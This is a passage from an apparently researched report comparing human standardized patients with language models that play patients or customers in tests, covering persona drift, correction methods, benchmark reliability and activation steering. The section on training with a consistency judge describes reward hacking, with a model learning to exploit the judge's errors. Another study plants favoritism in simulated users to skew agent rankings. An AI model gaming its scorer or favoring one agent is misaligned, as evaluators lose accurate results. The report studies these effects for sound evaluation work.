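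After 50 hours of training, the actors must keep to the role with at least 90% fidelity throughout the visits. Trainers score them on factual accuracy, tone of voice, level of emotion and nonverbal signs of pain. They listen to covert recordings of the first 15 visits, each within two working days, then to every third recording, and to more if an actor needs feedback.

Doing most of the listening early makes sense, because a trainer who catches a systematic error on the first visit can prevent it on all the later ones. Subsequent checks mainly guard against drift. Sound recordings limit what trainers can catch, though, because they don't capture facial expressions such as a grimace.

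The researchers also planned for situations that would push an actor out of his role. A talkative doctor might answer all the assertive patient's questions before he can ask them, which would make the patient look passive, so the actors who play this patient have spare questions ready. Actors in the two versions of the role train separately and never discuss the versions with each other.

The 90% is a target in the study's design, so it is not evidence that the monitoring works. Reaching it would not guarantee a fair comparison either, because an assertive patient who got every fact right but forgot to ask his questions might still score well.

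### Ratings and comments at McMaster

Someone has to identify a fault before it can be corrected, and rating scales are poor at this. In *Quality in Standardized Patient Training and Delivery*, Uzelli Yılmaz, Last and colleagues (2022) analyzed 138 feedback forms that trainers and instructors at McMaster University in Canada filled in between 2014 and 2020. Each form has ratings from 1 (needs to be retrained) to 5 (excellent) and space for comments. The trainers later go over the written reports with the standardized patients.

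Nearly all the ratings were close to the maximum. Trainers gave SPs an average of 4.84 for knowledge of the case, 4.86 for appropriate responses and 4.71 for affect (how they expressed emotion). No trainer gave less than 4 for appropriate responses.

The comments were far more useful than the scores. One trainer wrote that an SP "gave out case information far too easily". Another comment described an SP who was supposed to be short of breath but showed no sign of it until the physical examination. A third described an SP who said several times that she was angry, in the same soft voice she used for everything else. An SP would know what to change after reading any of these comments, but not after seeing a score of 4.

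Some comments also show why a trainer should ask about a fault before correcting it. One SP's description of the character's home differed drastically from the script, and the trainer made a note to find out whether somebody had told the SP to change it. Another trainer noticed an SP being generous with information, which would be an error in an exam, but accepted it because the student was a beginner and the interview would otherwise have stalled.

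The forms cover only a small part of the program's work. McMaster's SPs provide about 10,000 hours of teaching and assessment a year, but there were only 138 forms in six years, or about 23 a year. Uzelli Yılmaz and colleagues also did not follow the SPs to see whether they improved.

### How little is known about feedback

Hardly anyone else has followed SPs in this way. *Assessment of simulated participant professional performance in health professional education* (León-Ariza, Ríos-Villarreal and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 52 studies that assessed SPs' performance. Only two were randomized trials, and three quarters were mainly about something else. The reviewers found no validated tool designed to track an SP's performance over time or to relate changes in it to training. They propose randomly assigning SPs to structured feedback or ordinary preparation and comparing their later performances.

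The closest study to such an experiment is small and has no control group. In *Training simulated patients* (2009), Perera, Perera and colleagues filmed nine SPs at a medical school in Kuala Lumpur, each in eight consultations. The SPs watched their own recordings and assessed themselves with a structured form. They then met to comment on one another's recordings, and a tutor added feedback. Two months later, the researchers filmed them again.

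Students and tutors who did not know about the training rated both sets of recordings. The average authenticity score rose from 3.11 to 3.46, and the overall consultation rating rose from 7.06 to 8.26 out of 10. The SPs thought they had learned more from the group session than from watching themselves, which fits Tamblyn's finding that performers could not spot their own bad encounters.

The improvement may have had other causes. The SPs had two more months of experience, they knew they were getting special attention, and the second set of recordings used different cases, which may have been easier to play. The SPs also assessed themselves with a form based on the raters' instrument, a modified version of the Maastricht assessment, so they had practiced the qualities the raters scored. There is almost no evidence for choosing between a written comment, a video session and a rehearsal.

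### Correcting a model in mid-conversation

Controlled experiments are much easier to run on models, because a researcher can start the same role hundreds of times and correct it differently each time. In *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026) did this with the role of a student with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) who is telling a friend about the school day. GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen 3.6 35B each played the student, and DeepSeek also played the friend. The student's symptoms were frequent in half of the conversations and occasional in the other half.

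Each conversation had 28 turns, 14 from each speaker. After every four turns, the same four models read only those turns, without seeing the persona, and rated the student on 18 symptoms from an adult ADHD questionnaire. They scored each symptom from 0 to 3, so the total could range from 0 to 54. The researchers averaged the four models' scores.

They compared three kinds of correction:

- **The whole persona:** the model receives its full description again.
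- **A short reminder:** two sentences tell the model to remember its persona and continue in a way that reflects it.
- **Specific feedback:** another copy of DeepSeek compares the latest symptom ratings with the first ones, reads the persona and the last four turns, and writes two to four sentences on what the student should do more or less of.

One way to correct the portrayal of the hairdresser would be to paste in her entire blueprint. Another would be to give specific feedback, which could mean telling the model that she has stopped seeming embarrassed and should apologize for her hands the next time the candidate mentions them.

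Some groups received corrections on a fixed schedule, after the second, fourth and sixth ratings. Other groups received a correction after any rating from the second to the sixth that differed from the first by at least about 4.3 points. Including a control group that received no corrections, there were six conditions of 200 conversations each, or 1,200 in all.

| Correction | Timing | Average score, first and last rating | Median change | Reduction in the rate of decline after the second rating |
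|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 27.5, 7.6 | −21.0 | – |
| Short reminder | Fixed | 26.9, 10.9 | −15.5 | 22% |
| Short reminder | Triggered by drift | 26.6, 10.6 | −15.2 | 27% |
| Whole persona | Fixed | 26.3, 13.2 | −13.2 | 35% |
| Whole persona | Triggered by drift | 26.2, 12.9 | −12.9 | 38% |
| Specific feedback | Triggered by drift | 26.6, 18.9 | −6.9 | 87% |

Without correction, the student had lost most of the symptoms by the end. Every correction slowed the decline but didn't stop it. Correcting with the whole persona worked somewhat better overall than the short reminder, though the difference was not statistically significant for frequent or occasional symptoms alone. For occasional symptoms, the short reminder was not significantly better than no correction.

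The 87% figure describes only what happened after the second rating. Scores had already fallen steeply between the first and second ratings, before any correction could take effect. Over the whole conversation, the median student with specific feedback lost 6.9 points, about two thirds less than the 21.0 lost in the control group.

### Why triggering made no difference

Correcting the model only when drift was measured did no better than correcting it on a fixed schedule, even though the triggered groups usually got more corrections. The median triggered conversation had five short reminders or four repetitions of the whole persona, compared with three of either on the fixed schedule.

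One likely reason is that a triggered correction comes only after the portrayal has slipped, while a scheduled one can come before. The threshold was also so low that most conversations kept crossing it, so the triggered groups received corrections at nearly regular intervals. A higher threshold would mean fewer corrections but would let the student drift further before each one. In extra runs, Leins and colleagues gave five scheduled corrections instead of three, and the scores fell only slightly less than with three.

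The corrections also wore off quickly. The student's score rose by an average of 0.8 points when a scheduled repetition of the persona came between two ratings, and fell by an average of 5.2 when none did. The second figure includes the steep early fall, so it exaggerates the difference, but the scores did rise and fall with the schedule.

This is partly due to the design. The researchers showed each correction to the model for a single reply and then deleted it from the conversation. It worked like a reminder to an SP from behind the one-way mirror, except that an SP would remember it. Leaving the correction in place might have made its effect last longer, but nobody tested that. The final rating in the scheduled groups also came just after the last correction, so those students probably looked steadier at the end than they had been two turns earlier.

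### What the symptom scores leave open

The corrections were meant to return the student to the first rating in the conversation, which may not have matched the written persona. If the hairdresser starts at level 2 embarrassment when her blueprint says level 1, this method would keep her at level 2. The model that wrote the specific feedback was given the persona, but its numerical targets came from the opening turns. Leins and colleagues acknowledge that their method can preserve a portrayal that was wrong from the start.

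Part of the decline may come from the scoring rather than the portrayal. Tamblyn's raters could mark a feature "not asked", but the ADHD questionnaire has no such option, so the judges had to score all 18 symptoms from four turns. A student who describes losing his homework in the second turn has no reason to describe it again in the tenth, so that symptom's score falls even though his character hasn't changed. This can't explain the whole decline, because restlessness and distraction should show in how he talks as well as in his stories. But a correction that keeps every symptom visible in every four turns could make the student talk about his ADHD constantly. The researchers did not measure how natural the conversations were.

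The symptom scale also determined when to correct a portrayal, what the monitoring model should correct, and how the result was scored. The corrected students could therefore score better on the scale without being more convincing in other respects. The judges agreed very closely (ICC 0.97 for their average), but they were all language models, and no person checked whether the corrected students seemed more like students with ADHD.

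Specific feedback came only with triggered timing. That probably matters less than it otherwise would, because timing made no difference to the other two kinds of correction. It is harder to tell which part of the feedback produced the effect. The advice was fresh, tied to the current topic, based on 18 measurements, and came from a second model, and any of these features might account for much of the effect.

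A control group that received irrelevant messages would also have helped in Leins and colleagues' experiment, because some of the benefit of the weaker corrections could have come from the interruption itself. When Ding and colleagues gave coding assistants a short reminder, the assistants recovered 8.1 percentage points of compliance with strict formats, no more than they did after a placebo that had the same structure but didn't mention the persona.

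Even so, the order of the results is plausible and agrees with the McMaster forms. The reminder "Remember your persona" gives about as little information about what to correct as a score of 4 out of 5. Repeating the whole persona on a fixed schedule is a simple method that can be used now. It needs no judges and works better than nothing.

### Training on the consistency score

All of these corrections leave the model unchanged. Abdulhai and colleagues instead retrained a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, using reinforcement learning. A judge scores the model's replies, and training makes replies like the high-scoring ones more likely. The score was prompt-to-line consistency, the share of replies that fit the persona. The model learned to play people making conversation, students with a preferred way of learning, and patients in therapy.

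Abdulhai and colleagues state that this reduced inconsistency by over 55%. The figure seems to be based on the 58.5% rise in the chat partner's score. Inconsistency itself, the share of replies that do not fit the persona, fell by more than that in all three roles.

| Role | Consistency before | Consistency after | Rise in consistency | Fall in inconsistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat partner | 0.619 | 0.981 | 58.5% | 95% |
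| Student | 0.824 | 0.994 | 20.6% | 97% |
| Patient | 0.657 | 0.904 | 37.6% | 72% |

Patients were the hardest role to improve. Training the model to imitate the example conversations lowered its patients' consistency to 0.561, although it worked as well as reinforcement learning for the chat partner. Patients trained with reinforcement learning still became less consistent in longer conversations, falling from 0.953 at ten lines to 0.877 at sixty, while the untrained model's patients fell from 0.738 to 0.571.

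These gains are larger than those Leins and colleagues achieved with reminders, but the two studies measured different things. Retraining also removes the need to interrupt the conversation. But it requires access to the model's weights, which rules out most of the leading commercial models, and it took about ten hours on several expensive processors for each role. The researchers tested the model in new conversations using personas it had already practiced, so it is unclear how well it would play others.

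### When the score becomes the goal

The same judge rewarded the model during training and graded it afterwards, using the same measure. Reinforcement learning encourages any reply the judge scores highly, including those it scores highly by mistake. A rising score can therefore mean that the portrayal has improved, that the model has learned to exploit the judge's errors, or both.

An example conversation from Abdulhai and colleagues shows how this could go wrong. Henry is a 47-year-old construction manager who hides his feelings behind jokes and thinks talking about them is a waste of time. He brushes off the therapist for several turns, then admits in his fifth reply that he is afraid people will find out he is less put together than he pretends. The judge marked this as inconsistent because the Henry in the prompt doesn't open up.

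A therapist would call it progress that Henry opened up. The judge scored each reply without the rest of the conversation, so its scores couldn't account for the five turns the therapist had spent getting him to do so. A model trained on many such scores would learn to play a Henry who never opens up, and trainee therapists who practiced on him would come to believe that nothing they say makes a difference.

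The researchers had good reason to want stubborn patients, because untrained models tend to play depressed people who cheer up after a few kind words. But they acknowledge that their method may also penalize justified changes. When they had GPT-4o-mini rate the retrained model's conversations on other qualities, its patients scored 85% for clarity but only 40% for adaptivity and 35% for informativeness. They did not report the same ratings for the untrained model, so the training may not have caused the low scores. Retraining hardly changed the model's general ability to follow instructions.

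A persona specification with rules for how the character changes would reduce the problem. In the hairdresser's blueprint, she becomes less embarrassed when the candidate is kind. A judge given the blueprint and the candidate's last message could therefore reward her for relaxing after a kind message and mark her down for relaxing without a reason.

### Correcting toward the blueprint

An SP's trainer works from a document written before the performance. If the hairdresser is too embarrassed in her first encounter, the trainer brings her embarrassment down to level 1 and doesn't treat that encounter as the standard. Model testers can do the same by taking every target from the persona specification, including targets for the opening turns.

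The other useful habit is to have somebody else check the result, like the independent clinician in Barrows's method. SP programs do not always manage this, as Perera and colleagues' study shows, but a model's tester can do it cheaply. For the hairdresser, the whole procedure might look like this:

1. Score a set of conversations against the blueprint and find the items that go wrong most often.
2. Write a correction that names the item and the behavior the blueprint requires, without using the wording of any test question.
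3. Run new conversations with differently worded questions. Give some the correction, some an irrelevant message of the same length, and some nothing.
4. Have a rater who doesn't know which conversations had the correction score them all against the checklist.
5. Ask a clinician who has not seen the checklist how believable each patient is.
6. Look at the items that were right before, in case the correction has damaged them.

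The checklist can serve in both the first and fourth steps because it comes directly from the blueprint. A hairdresser who gets more of its items right when answering new questions really is more accurate. Scores for manner are less direct, so the fifth step needs a different instrument and preferably a person.

If the hairdresser mentions her eczema too early in 20% of conversations and the correction cuts that to 10%, a tester needs about 200 conversations in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. No SP program could ask one performer to do that many, but a model can complete them in an afternoon.

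Correcting a patient in mid-conversation works better for mood than for facts. A patient who has become too cheerful can become sadder again, but if she has already mentioned her eczema, a reminder can only keep her from revealing more. Facts need to be checked before the reply reaches the candidate, which is possible with a model but not with a human SP. Abdulhai and colleagues did something similar when they created their training conversations. They had the model rewrite any reply that departed from its role, but many inconsistent replies still got through.

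Some portrayals will not improve, so it helps to decide in advance when to give up. One SP whom Tong and colleagues interviewed could retake the assessment only once. A tester could limit prompt revisions to two or three, then try the same blueprint on another model.

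## How portrayal errors distort test results

If two SPs playing the hairdresser in parallel circuits both wrongly say that she wears gloves, scores fall and more candidates may miss a fixed pass mark, but the candidates' ranking hardly changes. If only one SP makes the mistake, a candidate's score depends partly on which circuit they were assigned to.

Errors can also help some candidates more than others. If the hairdresser volunteers her childhood eczema, a weak candidate learns about it without asking, while a strong candidate who would have asked gains nothing. The station then distinguishes between them less well, even though the SP treated them alike.

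### Higher scores with less accurate patients

Tamblyn looked for such effects by comparing SPs' accuracy with students' scores in 632 encounters from the 1987 and 1988 exams. Scores mostly fell as accuracy rose, the opposite of what would be expected if inaccurate patients misled students.

| Student's score | Change for each 10-point rise in SP accuracy | Who scored it |
|---|---|---|
| Overall | −0.6 points, not significant | SPs and faculty |
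| Data collection | −1.5 points, significant only after a log transformation | SPs |
| Diagnosis | None | Faculty |
| Interpersonal skills | −1.2 points | SPs |
| Management | −3.0 points | Faculty |

Tamblyn's abstract reports a significant inverse relationship between accuracy and competence score, but the relationship holds only for parts of the score, not the total.

One possible explanation is that inaccurate performers are also lenient raters. When SPs later rescored recordings of the same students, the six SPs whose portrayals were less than 80% accurate gave an average score of 69.6%, and the twelve whose portrayals were at least 95% accurate gave 66.1%. The difference could be due to chance (p = 0.07). Each SP scored only the case she had played, so the more generous group may have had easier cases.

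Leniency can't explain the result for management, because faculty scored students' written answers. Tamblyn suggests that inaccurate SPs may have accidentally revealed helpful information that the accuracy checklist did not cover. Differences between cases may matter too, since a case that is easy to play can be hard to manage. Among performers who shared a case, management scores fell as accuracy rose in 10 of 24 cases and rose with accuracy in 11, so there was no consistent pattern.

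### When one item matters

An average accuracy score can hide the errors most likely to matter. Two SPs played a woman with headaches whose husband abuses her. One was 98% accurate and the other 100%. The less accurate SP made mistakes on only one item: she denied being otherwise healthy, which gave students other problems to pursue. Her students averaged 57% overall, while her colleague's averaged 63%, and her students' management scores were 17 points lower.

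In the severe allergic reaction case, one SP averaged 95% accuracy and the other 99%, but their students' scores for data collection differed by about 17 points. The less accurate SP made errors on three of the seven items. Neither case had enough students to show that the errors caused these gaps. Still, both cases support Tamblyn's suggestion to weight each item by its importance to the student's task. For the hairdresser, the missing gloves would count for more than the exact length of the flare-up.

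Standardized patients (SPs) who played the same case volunteered different amounts of information. The difference was significant in three of 15 cases in 1987, where it was at least 9 percentage points, and in one of 16 cases in 1988. Tamblyn could not get an unbiased estimate of how this affected scores, because the SPs who volunteered the information also scored the students.

### Errors in playing and errors in recording

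A later study used videotapes of 53 visits to check separately how accurately standardized patients (SPs) presented their cases and how accurately they documented the visits. The doctors did not know which patients were SPs. The SPs presented 96.45% of the case content accurately, and their presentation errors did not affect the doctors' quality-of-care scores.

Recording errors by standardized patients (SPs) affected doctors' scores. The less accurate an SP's record was, the higher the doctor's score tended to be, with correlations of 0.38 for the overall score, 0.55 for history taking and 0.36 for patient education. For example, an SP raises a doctor's score by recording a question the doctor never asked. This is consistent with leniency explaining some of Tamblyn's results.

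The finding about presentation is less certain. Nearly all the SPs were accurate, which left little variation to study. With only 53 visits, the researchers had an 80% chance of detecting a correlation only if it was about 0.38 or larger. Even so, if a program's SPs already present 96% of their facts correctly and also score the candidates, the program would probably gain more from checking the SPs' records than from further rehearsal.

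### When a model plays the customer

Developers often test an agent, a model that carries out tasks with software tools, by having a second model play the customer or patient. The second model's errors can change the agent's score.

*UserProxyBench* (Jain and Sandhu, 2026) measured this effect by giving the same agent, GPT-5.5, the same 375 customer-service tasks with seven models playing the customer. The agent's average success rate ranged from 64.4% to 79.6%, depending only on which model played the customer. The agent attempted each task once with each customer model, so the smaller gaps may be due to chance, but a gap of 15 points over 375 tasks is too large for that.

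They also checked whether the customers followed their instructions. In 24.4% of the agent's successful conversations, the customer had broken at least one instruction. The most common fault, giving information before the agent asked for it, occurred in 480 conversations, and the agent's success rate in those was only 4.3 percentage points lower on average. Customers strayed from their goal much less often, for instance by stopping too early, but the success rate was 51.5 points lower when they did.

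Early disclosure still distorts the result by making the task easier. Among successful conversations, the agent made about one fewer tool call when the customer had disclosed too much, but it earned the same score. Similarly, a candidate who is told about the hairdresser's eczema without asking may reach the right diagnosis, but the examiners learn less about how well the candidate takes a history.

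Examiners can reduce the problem through the scoring rules. *KlinikeBench* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) credits a model playing the doctor for a topic in the patient's history only if the model asked about it. A fact the patient volunteers earns no credit, although it may still help the doctor reach the diagnosis.

### Simulated customers and real ones

A simulated customer can also follow its instructions perfectly and still be easier to serve than a real person. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people who played the customers in 165 tasks. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulators. The simulators were usually more polite, gave more complete information at the start and complained less when something went wrong.

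The people were also following written instructions, and their mistakes may have caused some of the agent's failures. The human rate is therefore a guide to how agents do with ordinary people, not with people who follow instructions perfectly. In this report's terms, Jain and Sandhu measured accuracy, while Zhou, Sun and colleagues were closer to measuring authenticity.

In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found that simulated customers can make tasks look harder or easier than they are. They chose 18 shopping tasks at six levels of difficulty, defined by how often GPT-4o succeeded in five attempts with a simulated customer. GPT-4o had never succeeded on the hardest tasks in those attempts, but it succeeded 30.8% of the time with people in the United States. On tasks where it had succeeded in 60% of the simulated attempts, it succeeded 39.0% of the time with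 people.

Part of the gap on the hardest tasks probably comes from how the researchers chose them. An agent that succeeds at a task 20% of the time still has a 33% chance of failing all five attempts, so some of these tasks were probably easier than they looked. The fall from 60% to 39.0% is harder to explain this way.

### When rankings change

Many people use benchmarks to choose between models, so they care more about the order than the scores. Fang and colleagues had eight models play doctor on 50 tasks, with four models playing the patient, and described the ranking as relatively stable. But with 50 tasks and a pass rate of 30%, each score has a margin of error of about 13 points. In their full test of 333 tasks, the two best models were 0.6 points apart, so their order could easily depend on which model plays the patient or on chance.

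The effect of the performer also seems to depend on how much the blueprint leaves open. *MedRoundsQA* (2026) gives patients strict rules: answer from the medical record, say "don't know" if the question is unanswerable, and deny any symptom not in the record. When the researchers changed the model playing the patient, the doctor model's diagnostic accuracy on 100 cases stayed within two percentage points.

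Changing the patient's manner had a much larger effect in *VeriSim* (Mansouri, Marvania and colleagues, 2026). The researchers made patients forgetful, anxious, rambling or reluctant to disclose, while a checking program kept most of the facts consistent with the record. The doctor models' diagnostic accuracy fell by 15 to 25 percentage points, and models with 7 to 8 billion parameters lost 1.4 times as much accuracy as those with at least 70 billion. A benchmark with only clear, cooperative patients would therefore understate the gap between small and large models when patients are difficult.

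A low error rate does not guarantee that two performers are equally easy to deal with. In *AppWorld-UL* (2026), the researchers judged only four of 312 replies from simulated users to be wrong. Yet one of the agent's scores was 39.2 when GPT-4.1 played the user and 44.5 when GPT-5 did.

The case itself can distort results more than the performer does. *Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks?* (2026) examined models that supply a simulated patient's laboratory results. Telling these models the diagnosis made the laboratory results at most 1.4 percentage points more useful for identifying the disease. The written case descriptions made diagnosis much easier than the structured information available when the patient arrived. Some of that advantage may come from history a doctor could have obtained by asking, so it may not all be error.

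### Favoring one candidate

Rankings are most vulnerable when a performer treats candidates differently. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) planted ten faults in simulated users who work with an agent on projects such as web apps. For one fault, they told the simulated user to favor a particular agent by excusing its errors and accepting imperfect work. They then ranked the agents by how often the simulated users accepted, corrected or rejected each agent's work, and compared that ranking with one based on real users.

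They measured the agreement between rankings with Kendall's tau:

tau = (pairs of agents in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) ÷ all pairs

Favoritism lowered tau by 0.04, which means about one more pair in 50 was in the wrong order. The average effect is small, but it matters a great deal to a developer whose agent is in such a pair.

The researchers also tried three existing sets of measures for judging simulated users. These detected five or six of the ten faults, and none detected favoritism. When the researchers told simulated users to approve broken work, one set's best measure scored them above normal users in about 99% of comparisons, which shows that an agreeable user can seem very consistent with its role.

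The researchers' own measures detected all ten faults, but they designed those measures after seeing where the other measures failed. Their ranking measure also had trouble with mild favoritism. When only 10% of conversations were biased, it ranked the unbiased group higher 55% of the time, only slightly above the 50% expected by chance.

In this setup, the simulated user both performs and rates, as Tamblyn's SPs did. If someone else scored the agent's finished work, favoritism would have one less way to affect the ranking. The user could still give a favored agent better information, so testers should also hide the agents' names from the user.

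### Splitting up the variance

To decide how to improve a test, its designers need to know how much of the variation in scores comes from each source. Generalizability theory, which the psychologist Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in a 1972 book, provides a way to estimate this. A generalizability study splits the variance in scores among sources such as performers, encounters and raters. A decision study then predicts how reliable the scores would be with more or fewer of each.

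Suppose a school wants to know which SPs portray their role most accurately. It scores several encounters with each SP, and every rater scores every encounter. The variances in this illustration are invented:

- 16 for real differences between performers
- 64 for differences between one performer's encounters
- 4 for differences in how strict the raters are
- 16 for the residual, which is everything else

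Averaging over more encounters or raters shrinks the variance that comes from them. With *n*(e) encounters per performer and *n*(r) raters:

reliability = 16 ÷ (16 + 64 ÷ *n*(e) + 4 ÷ *n*(r) + 16 ÷ (*n*(e) × *n*(r)))

| Encounters per performer | Raters | Calculation | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 16 ÷ (16 + 64 + 4 + 16) | 0.16 |
| 1 | 10 | 16 ÷ (16 + 64 + 0.4 + 1.6) | 0.20 |
| 10 | 2 | 16 ÷ (16 + 6.4 + 2 + 0.8) | 0.63 |
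| 40 | 2 | 16 ÷ (16 + 1.6 + 2 + 0.2) | 0.81 |

Adding nine raters to a single encounter barely improves reliability, because most of the error comes from differences between encounters. With 40 encounters, the largest remaining source of error is differences in how strict the raters are. With two raters, reliability cannot exceed 16 ÷ 18, or 0.89, no matter how many encounters there are.

These figures are for absolute decisions, such as whether an SP reaches 90% accuracy. *Evaluating Nonuniform Dependability Across Response Conditions* (2026) calls this kind of reliability an index of dependability, as distinct from the generalizability coefficient, which is for relative comparisons. If the school only wants to rank its SPs, the 4 ÷ *n*(r) term drops out, because a strict rater lowers everyone's score equally and doesn't change the ranking. Ten encounters with two raters then give a reliability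 of 0.69 instead of 0.63.

### When the performer is the error

An exam is meant to measure the candidates, so differences between the performers who play the patient count as error. The same applies to a benchmark that uses simulated customers to compare agents.

Tamblyn summarizes two earlier sets of exam data analyzed this way. About half of the explained variance came from some students doing better on some cases and raters scoring differently depending on the case. Differences in raters' general strictness accounted for only about 2% of the explained variance in data collection, but 9% in communication.

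Nobody had measured how much the SPs' portrayals contributed to error in the scores. Each SP usually plays only one case, so if candidates do badly on it, the scores alone can't show whether the case is hard or the SP is misleading. Separating the two requires at least two SPs who play the same case for comparable groups of candidates. Tamblyn put the cost of each case at about $1,000 for every 100 students, and a stable score for diagnosis could require 40 to 50 cases. Even a modest reduction in error could therefore save money by reducing the number of cases needed.

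Seeing many SPs in one exam partly protects candidates from a single bad performance. *The Use of Standardized Patient Assessments for Certification and Licensure Decisions* (Boulet, Smee and colleagues, 2009) describes a Canadian licensing exam with 12 equally weighted stations. If one SP's error lowers a candidate's score at one station by 12 points, the candidate's average falls by one point. The error can still turn a pass into a fail, since candidates must also pass a minimum number of stations.

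Many benchmarks lack this protection. Chen and colleagues tested 16 models as general practitioners, with GPT-4o-mini playing every patient. The cases and personas varied, but this was like having one actor play every patient in an exam. If that actor is unusually easy for one kind of doctor to talk to, those doctors have an advantage in every case.

Adding more cases can't remove that advantage. Suppose the variance is 16 for real differences between agents, 64 for how agents' results vary by task, and 4 for how well each agent gets on with each simulated customer. Leaving out other sources of error:

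| Design | Conversations per agent | Calculation | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 tasks, one simulator | 1,000 | 16 ÷ (16 + 0.064 + 4) | 0.80 |
| 100 tasks, each with four simulators | 400 | 16 ÷ (16 + 0.64 + 1) | 0.91 |

The smaller test is more reliable because it averages over several performers. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) makes the same point about benchmarks that rely on LLM judges, where some of the error remains no matter how many items are run.

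The real variances will differ from these, so testers should estimate them before choosing a design. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) recommends a small pilot study that varies the factors expected to vary in actual use. For a simulated patient, a tester could run 20 cases with three models playing the patient, two wordings of the prompt and three repetitions of each combination. That makes 360 conversations for each model under test.

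### How many encounters to score

Tamblyn faced a simpler version of this problem in deciding how many encounters to tape for each case. Nobody had measured how much SPs' accuracy varied, and people had in effect assumed that it did not vary at all. Tamblyn planned for a standard deviation of either 5 or 10 percentage points. For an average over *n* encounters with a standard deviation of *s*:

95% margin of error = 1.96 × *s* ÷ √*n*

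With a standard deviation of 10 points and 24 encounters, the margin is 1.96 × 10 ÷ 4.9, or about 4 points either way. Halving it to 2 points would take 96 encounters. Tamblyn judged 24 per case to be the most the schools could practically collect, and added 15% more in case some tapes were unusable.

The calculation treats the 24 encounters as independent, but they came from only a few performers. Two encounters with the same SP tend to be more alike than two encounters with different SPs. If each performer contributes *m* encounters, and ρ is the share of the variance that lies between performers, the encounters are worth only this many independent ones:

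effective number = *n* ÷ (1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ)

Suppose two SPs contribute 12 encounters each, and ρ is 0.16, as in the school's example. The effective number of encounters is 24 ÷ 2.76, or about 9, and the margin grows from 4 points to at least 6.6. The 4-point margin is still reasonable if a school only wants to know how accurately these two SPs perform, but it needs the wider margin to judge how accurately people play the case in general.

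### Performers and encounters for a model

Someone testing a model has to decide what counts as a new performer. The table gives the closest human equivalents.

| What the tester changes | Closest human equivalent | What the comparison shows |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing; the same conversation runs again | One SP meeting an identical candidate twice | Random variation within one performer |
| The candidate's questions | One SP meeting a different candidate | How the portrayal varies with the conversation |
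| The wording of the role prompt | An SP who has learned from a different script, or a second SP | How much depends on the prompt |
| The model playing the role | A second SP | Differences between performers |

Repeating a test with one customer model doesn't show how much the result depends on that model. Seshadri and colleagues ran 115 shopping tasks three times with each of four models as the customer. The agent's success rate varied little between runs with the same customer model, with standard deviations of 1.2 to 3.5 percentage points, but its average ranged from 67.0% to 75.9% across customer models. Many runs with only Claude Sonnet 3.7 would have given a tester a precise estimate of the agent's success with that customer, but no sign that the rate would be nearly nine points higher with Sonnet 4.5.

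*The Dice Roll Method* (2026), a study of the brands that models recommend, uses generalizability theory to decide whether to add repetitions, models or both to an audit. If most of the variance lies between runs, repeating the same prompt is the most efficient way to improve the audit. If it lies between models, the tester should add models, preferably from different developers.

Even several simulators may not represent the range of real users. In Seshadri and colleagues' study, the same agent succeeded in 50.6% of tasks with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English. If four simulated customers all write like the first group, averaging their results will not reveal this difference.

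Testers can also mistake turns for separate encounters. If the hairdresser has said that her friend's cream is working, she will probably say so again when the candidate returns to it, so two wrong replies may come from one error. The formula for the effective number applies here too, with conversations in place of performers. If 20% of the variance lies between conversations, 200 replies from ten conversations of 20 turns are equivalent to about 42 independent replies, and 200 from 40 conversations of five turns to about 111. Shorter conversations are therefore better unless the tester is looking for drift.

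## Where people and models differ as performers

People and models make different kinds of mistakes when playing a role, and more runs or a longer checklist won't change that. A tester can still treat repeated runs of one model as repeated encounters with one standardized patient.

### What shows through when the role slips

An SP who loses the role responds as herself, so her lapses differ from another performer's. If a candidate asks the SP playing the hairdresser something her brief doesn't cover, she might describe her own sister's eczema, use a medical word from an earlier job or let her bad mood affect her voice.

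A model often falls back on its default assistant character, as Luz de Araujo and colleagues found with HAL 9000 and Lestat. This makes its slips easier to predict than a human performer's, because a tester can list the assistant's habits in advance, while a trainer has to meet a performer before listing hers. If the hairdresser offers the candidate advice or sums up her own symptoms in a neat list, the model has probably slipped into its assistant character.

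*The Assistant Axis*, published in January 2026, describes a way to locate this default character inside a model. As a model writes, each of its layers turns the text into a long list of numbers, called activations. The researchers recorded these in three open models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B) and proceeded as follows:

1. They wrote five prompts for each of 275 roles, from editor to ghost, and asked the same 240 questions with each prompt. That gave 1,200 replies per role.
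2. An LLM judge sorted the replies by how fully the model had taken on the role, and the researchers discarded those in which it had not. They averaged the activations of the rest, which gave each role a position in the space of possible activations.
3. They averaged the activations of the model's replies to the same questions when it was behaving normally.
4. They subtracted the average of the fully played roles from the average for normal behavior.

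The result is a direction that leads from role-play toward the default assistant. If *v* is that direction, scaled to length 1, and *h* is the model's current activation, then:

position on the axis = *h* · *v*

The dot means multiplying the matching numbers and adding the products. A high position means the model is close to its assistant character.

The researchers also used a standard statistical method to find the main way the roles differ, and it gave a similar direction in all three models. Roles such as evaluator and consultant lay toward one end, with the default assistant almost at the extreme, and roles such as ghost and bard lay toward the other end.

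To test whether the direction affects behavior, the researchers steered the models along it. When they asked Qwen its name while it was playing a debugger, it normally said it was Qwen, a language model. When they steered it away from the assistant end, it said it was Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience.

### Conversations that move a model

To see what moves a model without such pushing, the researchers had other models pose as users. They ran 100 conversations of up to 15 turns on each of four subjects. All three models stayed near the assistant end when the user wanted help with coding or writing. They moved away from it when the user talked through emotional problems or discussed whether AI is conscious.

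A model's position depended mostly on what the user had just said. The meaning of the latest message accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in position, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. Models stayed near the assistant end when users asked for a checklist, an edit or a technical explanation, and moved away from it when users confided something emotional or demanded that the model describe an inner experience.

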